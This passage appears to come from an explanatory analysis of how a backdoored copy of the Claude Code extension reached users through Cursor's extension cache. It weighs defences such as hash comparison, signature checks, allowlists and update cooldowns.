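Disabling the key shut the attacker out of the bucket. Moving inference (running a trained model to answer requests) away from Fireworks was a precaution. It protects Cursor from further trouble there, but any other company that helps Cursor train models will also need access to its data. Digital Matters' *Cursor Malicious Extension Traced to a Key Issued to Fireworks AI* (2026) advises development teams to ask suppliers how they store the keys they receive. Cursor has not said whether it now does this.

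The network restrictions deal with that risk more directly, because a stolen key doesn't work outside the supplier's network. Cursor applied them "where possible", which suggests some credentials still work from other places. They also don't stop a thief who is already inside the supplier's network. In the later Fireworks breach, the intruder ran a program on Fireworks' own development machines, and a request from one of those could have looked legitimate.

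Cursor's credential rotation was thorough, because it included credentials that Cursor had no reason to think anyone had stolen. But Cursor did it only once, and did not say it would start replacing credentials on a schedule or using ones that expire within hours. Such short-lived credentials would be useless to anyone who found them in an old trace.

Secret scanning finds passwords and keys only after a company has stored them, and someone then has to replace each one. Removing credentials from traces during recording would be safer, because no unredacted copy would ever exist. Cursor has not said whether it has improved its redaction or will keep traces for less time.

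Cursor also redeployed all its production systems, installing them afresh to remove anything an intruder might have hidden there, and reviewed every internal service before switching it back on. Cursor says the attacker never reached production, so these steps were a precaution in case its findings were wrong. The outside forensic experts were useful for the same reason, because they may find signs of an intruder that a company's own staff overlook. Hiring them does not block an attack, however, and Cursor has not published a report from them.

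Cursor's list of changes includes nothing about who can write to the cache, though one stolen credential was enough to do so in October. Cursor could, for example, let only an automated program add files, and only after fetching them from Open VSX. The rebuild may have included a change like this, but Cursor gave no details of the rebuild.

### Has Cursor changed how it vets extensions?

Cursor has not reported a lasting change. It wrote that it "validated that all other extensions were authentic", but this check covered only the extensions in the marketplace at the time, and Cursor did not explain how it tested them. Rojas mentions the rebuilt marketplace but no new screening, and no later announcement of any had come to light by early December. Cursor may have added a check without describing it, as companies often keep their defences private.

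Cursor already vetted extensions before the attack. Its help page *Extensions*, which was online in August 2026, says that Cursor runs commercial security software on each extension before users can find it in search results or download it. Cursor blocks any that fail, and it keeps a blocklist that it updates as it learns of new threats.

The page also describes a badge for verified publishers. To get one, a publisher links its website and its Open VSX listing to each other, and Cursor checks the links. The badge confirms who the publisher is, so it could not have warned anyone on 29 October, when the altered copies appeared under Anthropic's genuine name.

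### Why screening uploads would not have caught the attack

Open VSX also screens extensions. After an earlier incident, the registry began scanning them automatically at publication for malicious code and embedded secrets, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). The foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes a plan for checks before publication, including one for extensions that imitate another publisher's name. The foundation expected these checks to catch "the most obvious issues" early.

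None of this would have helped in October if Cursor is right that Open VSX never held the malicious copies. Even a perfect scanner there would have checked only Anthropic's clean file and approved it.

Cursor's own scan was closer to the user, so its failure needs more explanation. If Cursor scanned each file once, when fetching it from Open VSX, the attacker avoided the scan by writing directly to the cache. If Cursor scanned the cached copy again before sending it to users, the scanner missed the backdoor. The first explanation seems more likely, but Cursor has not said when the scan took place.

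A second scan might have helped. The added code contained a private SSH key and instructions to change authorized_keys, both strong warning signs. But the Claude Code extension is hard to judge by its behaviour, because it is meant to run commands and edit files.

One user's account suggests that Cursor's scanning also missed cruder attacks. *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum from before the attack, describes what happened when the user let Cursor transfer their extensions from VS Code. In place of one, Cursor installed a malicious extension that someone had uploaded to Open VSX under the same name. The user found that it sent data to an outside website, and complained that its disguised code and the publisher's new GitHub account should have given it away. The extension had hundreds of installs before its removal.

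### Comparing cached files with the originals

The most direct defence against a swapped file is to compare it with the original, which does not require anyone to recognise the code as malicious. Cursor could compare the hash of each cached package with that of the same package on Open VSX, and refuse to send out any that differ. Hall found that the attacker had added code to the front of the genuine extension, so the hashes could not have matched.

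The effect of the comparison would depend on when Cursor made it. A check before every download could have stopped the malicious copies from reaching anyone. An hourly check of the whole cache would have cut the exposure from 11 hours to about one. A check made only when a file first enters the cache would have missed the later swap.

Cursor has never described regularly comparing its copies of extensions with the originals on Open VSX, although it may have done so in its one-time check of the other extensions. Companies that keep copies would have to make this comparison, since Open VSX holds the originals. VS Code normally downloads extensions from Microsoft's store, where publishers upload them directly, so there is no separate registry to compare with.

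The comparison could still fail in several ways:

- **The original is malicious.** If an attacker uploads a bad version to Open VSX, the cached copy will match it perfectly.
- **The attacker can change the reference.** If Cursor kept its list of correct hashes in the cache, the stolen credential might have allowed the attacker to alter the list as well.
- **There is no original on Open VSX.** Cursor supplies its own versions of some popular extensions that the registry lacks, and would need a separate record of what those files should contain.

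### Signatures that the editor checks

With a signature, the comparison happens on the user's computer. When a registry publishes a package, it can use a private key to compute a signature from the package's contents. The editor then uses the matching public key to check whether the signature is valid for the file. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid new signature without the private key.

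Microsoft built this check into VS Code and calls it repository signing. Pkg Stats' *node-ovsx-sign* describes an open-source alternative to Microsoft's signing software that other developers can use to sign extensions and that works with the same check in the editor. Open VSX also signs extensions, and before the attack Cursor already let Enterprise customers require a valid Open VSX signature before installation.

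That setting should have blocked the malicious copies. The attacker controlled Cursor's cache, but nothing Cursor has reported suggests they had Open VSX's signing key. Cursor could test this by looking for users who requested a malicious copy while their employer had the setting on, but it has not published a result. It has not announced that it will require signatures for everyone or offer the setting to customers on cheaper plans.

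How strictly the editor enforces the signature check matters as much as the signature. sourishkrout (2025), a developer investigating a fault in a different VS Code-based editor, quoted the VS Code source code that decides whether to reject an extension. That code rejected extensions with invalid signatures but accepted unsigned ones unless the editor's configuration required a signature. An attacker could therefore have removed the signature instead of forging one. The code also skipped this rejection in the standard Linux release of VS Code. It dates from 2025, and Cursor may have changed its own copy.

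Users can sometimes override a failed check. In *Vscode oss can't verify extensions*, a thread on the Manjaro Linux forum, someone using the open-source edition of VS Code tried to install a Python extension. The editor could not verify its signature but offered an "Install Anyway" button. People who often see that message for harmless extensions will learn to click the button. Automatic updates are safer in this respect if the editor refuses any that fail the check, because no one is asked to decide.

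A valid signature from Open VSX shows that a file has not changed since the registry signed it, but the file may have been malicious from the start. Someone with a stolen upload token could upload a malicious version, and the registry might sign it. The Eclipse Foundation reminded publishers to manage their tokens carefully when it announced its scanning in 2025.

### Lists of approved extensions

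Many companies allow their developers to install only certain extensions. Cursor supported this before the attack, letting administrators approve either a publisher or an individual extension. This helps against a stranger's extension with a convincing name, but as Heaton points out, it would not have stopped this attack. The altered copies had Anthropic's real extension ID, so any rule that allowed Claude Code would have allowed them too.

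He suggests approving particular versions of the most sensitive extensions, which VS Code lets administrators do. A company that had approved only 2.1.311 would not have installed either malicious version. But a company that had already approved 2.1.312 could have received the altered copy on any computer that installed it that morning, because the attacker changed the contents and kept the version number. Approving a specific hash would prevent this but would take more work with every release.

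### Would an 11-hour delay have protected users?

An update delay makes the editor wait until a new version of an extension has been public for a set number of hours before installing it. This gives other people time to find a malicious release and get it removed. Cursor calls its delay an install cooldown and applies it to both new installations and updates. The team setting was zero by default in August 2026, and Heaton reported on 11 November that the cooldown was still off by default.

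VS Code added a similar setting for automatic updates on 17 June 2026. In the Cursor forum thread *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user named jsimecek asked for the same feature and learned from a reply that Cursor already had it. Jsimecek cared enough about the risk to request the setting but didn't know it existed, so many others who would have wanted a delay probably hadn't turned one on.

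VS Code now waits two hours by default before it automatically updates most extensions, according to OffSeq, a threat intelligence service. That would have been far too short in October. For the delay to work, someone would have had to remove the malicious copies by 4:27 a.m. Pacific Time, but they stayed up for another nine hours. A commenter quoted by OffSeq said that most software package managers recommend waiting a couple of days.

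Heaton argues that any cooldown above about 12 hours would have kept the malicious versions off every machine. He wrote before Cursor disclosed that the attacker had put the files directly in the cache. That detail weakens his argument because Cursor counts the cooldown from a version's publication. If Anthropic had published a genuine 2.1.312 earlier, and Cursor kept using that release date, the cooldown could have ended before the attacker swapped the file.

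Suppose Anthropic had released the genuine version at 9 a.m. Pacific Time on 28 October (an invented time). For a developer who kept the editor open throughout, the table compares what would have happened in this case and in one where the version first appeared when the attacker added it.

| Update delay | Version first appears with the attacker's copy at 2:27 a.m. on 29 October | Genuine version appears at 9 a.m. on 28 October, and the attacker swaps it later |
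|---|---|---|
| None | Receives the malicious copy soon after 2:27 a.m. | Receives the genuine copy on 28 October |
| 2 hours | Receives the malicious copy from 4:27 a.m. | Receives the genuine copy on 28 October |
| 24 hours | Protected | Receives the malicious copy from 9 a.m. on 29 October |
| 48 hours | Protected | Protected |

In the second case, a 24-hour delay would have done harm. Without the delay, the developer would have had the genuine version before the attack began, and the editor would have had no reason to download the same version again.

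Cursor has not said when the genuine versions entered its marketplace or which release date its cooldown used for the altered files. A long delay would probably have protected many people, because most editors are waiting to install the newest version. The published facts don't support Heaton's claim that it would have protected every machine. Cursor could make the cooldown more reliable by restarting it whenever a file's hash changes.

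Waiting also delays security fixes. Once a publisher releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then use it against people who have not updated. Most releases do not fix an urgent flaw, so Heaton's claim that people lose "almost nothing" by waiting a day is true of most of them. It is less true of a coding agent like Claude Code, which can run commands and reads files and web pages that strangers may have written. A serious flaw in it could be dangerous within hours.

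VS Code reduces this drawback by letting users skip the wait with an Update button. Cursor's team cooldown is stricter. It overrides developers' own settings, so they cannot return to instant updates, and the administrator sets one delay, in hours, for the whole team. To get one urgent fix out early, the administrator may have to shorten the delay for every extension.

Heaton's recommended 24-hour delay is reasonable for a company with someone who follows security news and can shorten the delay when necessary. A malicious update can give an attacker access to everything a developer can open, while waiting a day for an ordinary fix rarely matters. The choice is harder for a freelancer, who may not hear about an urgent fix until the delay has run out. A required signature would have protected better against this kind of attack, because it would not have depended on when anyone noticed the altered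 files and would not have delayed genuine updates.
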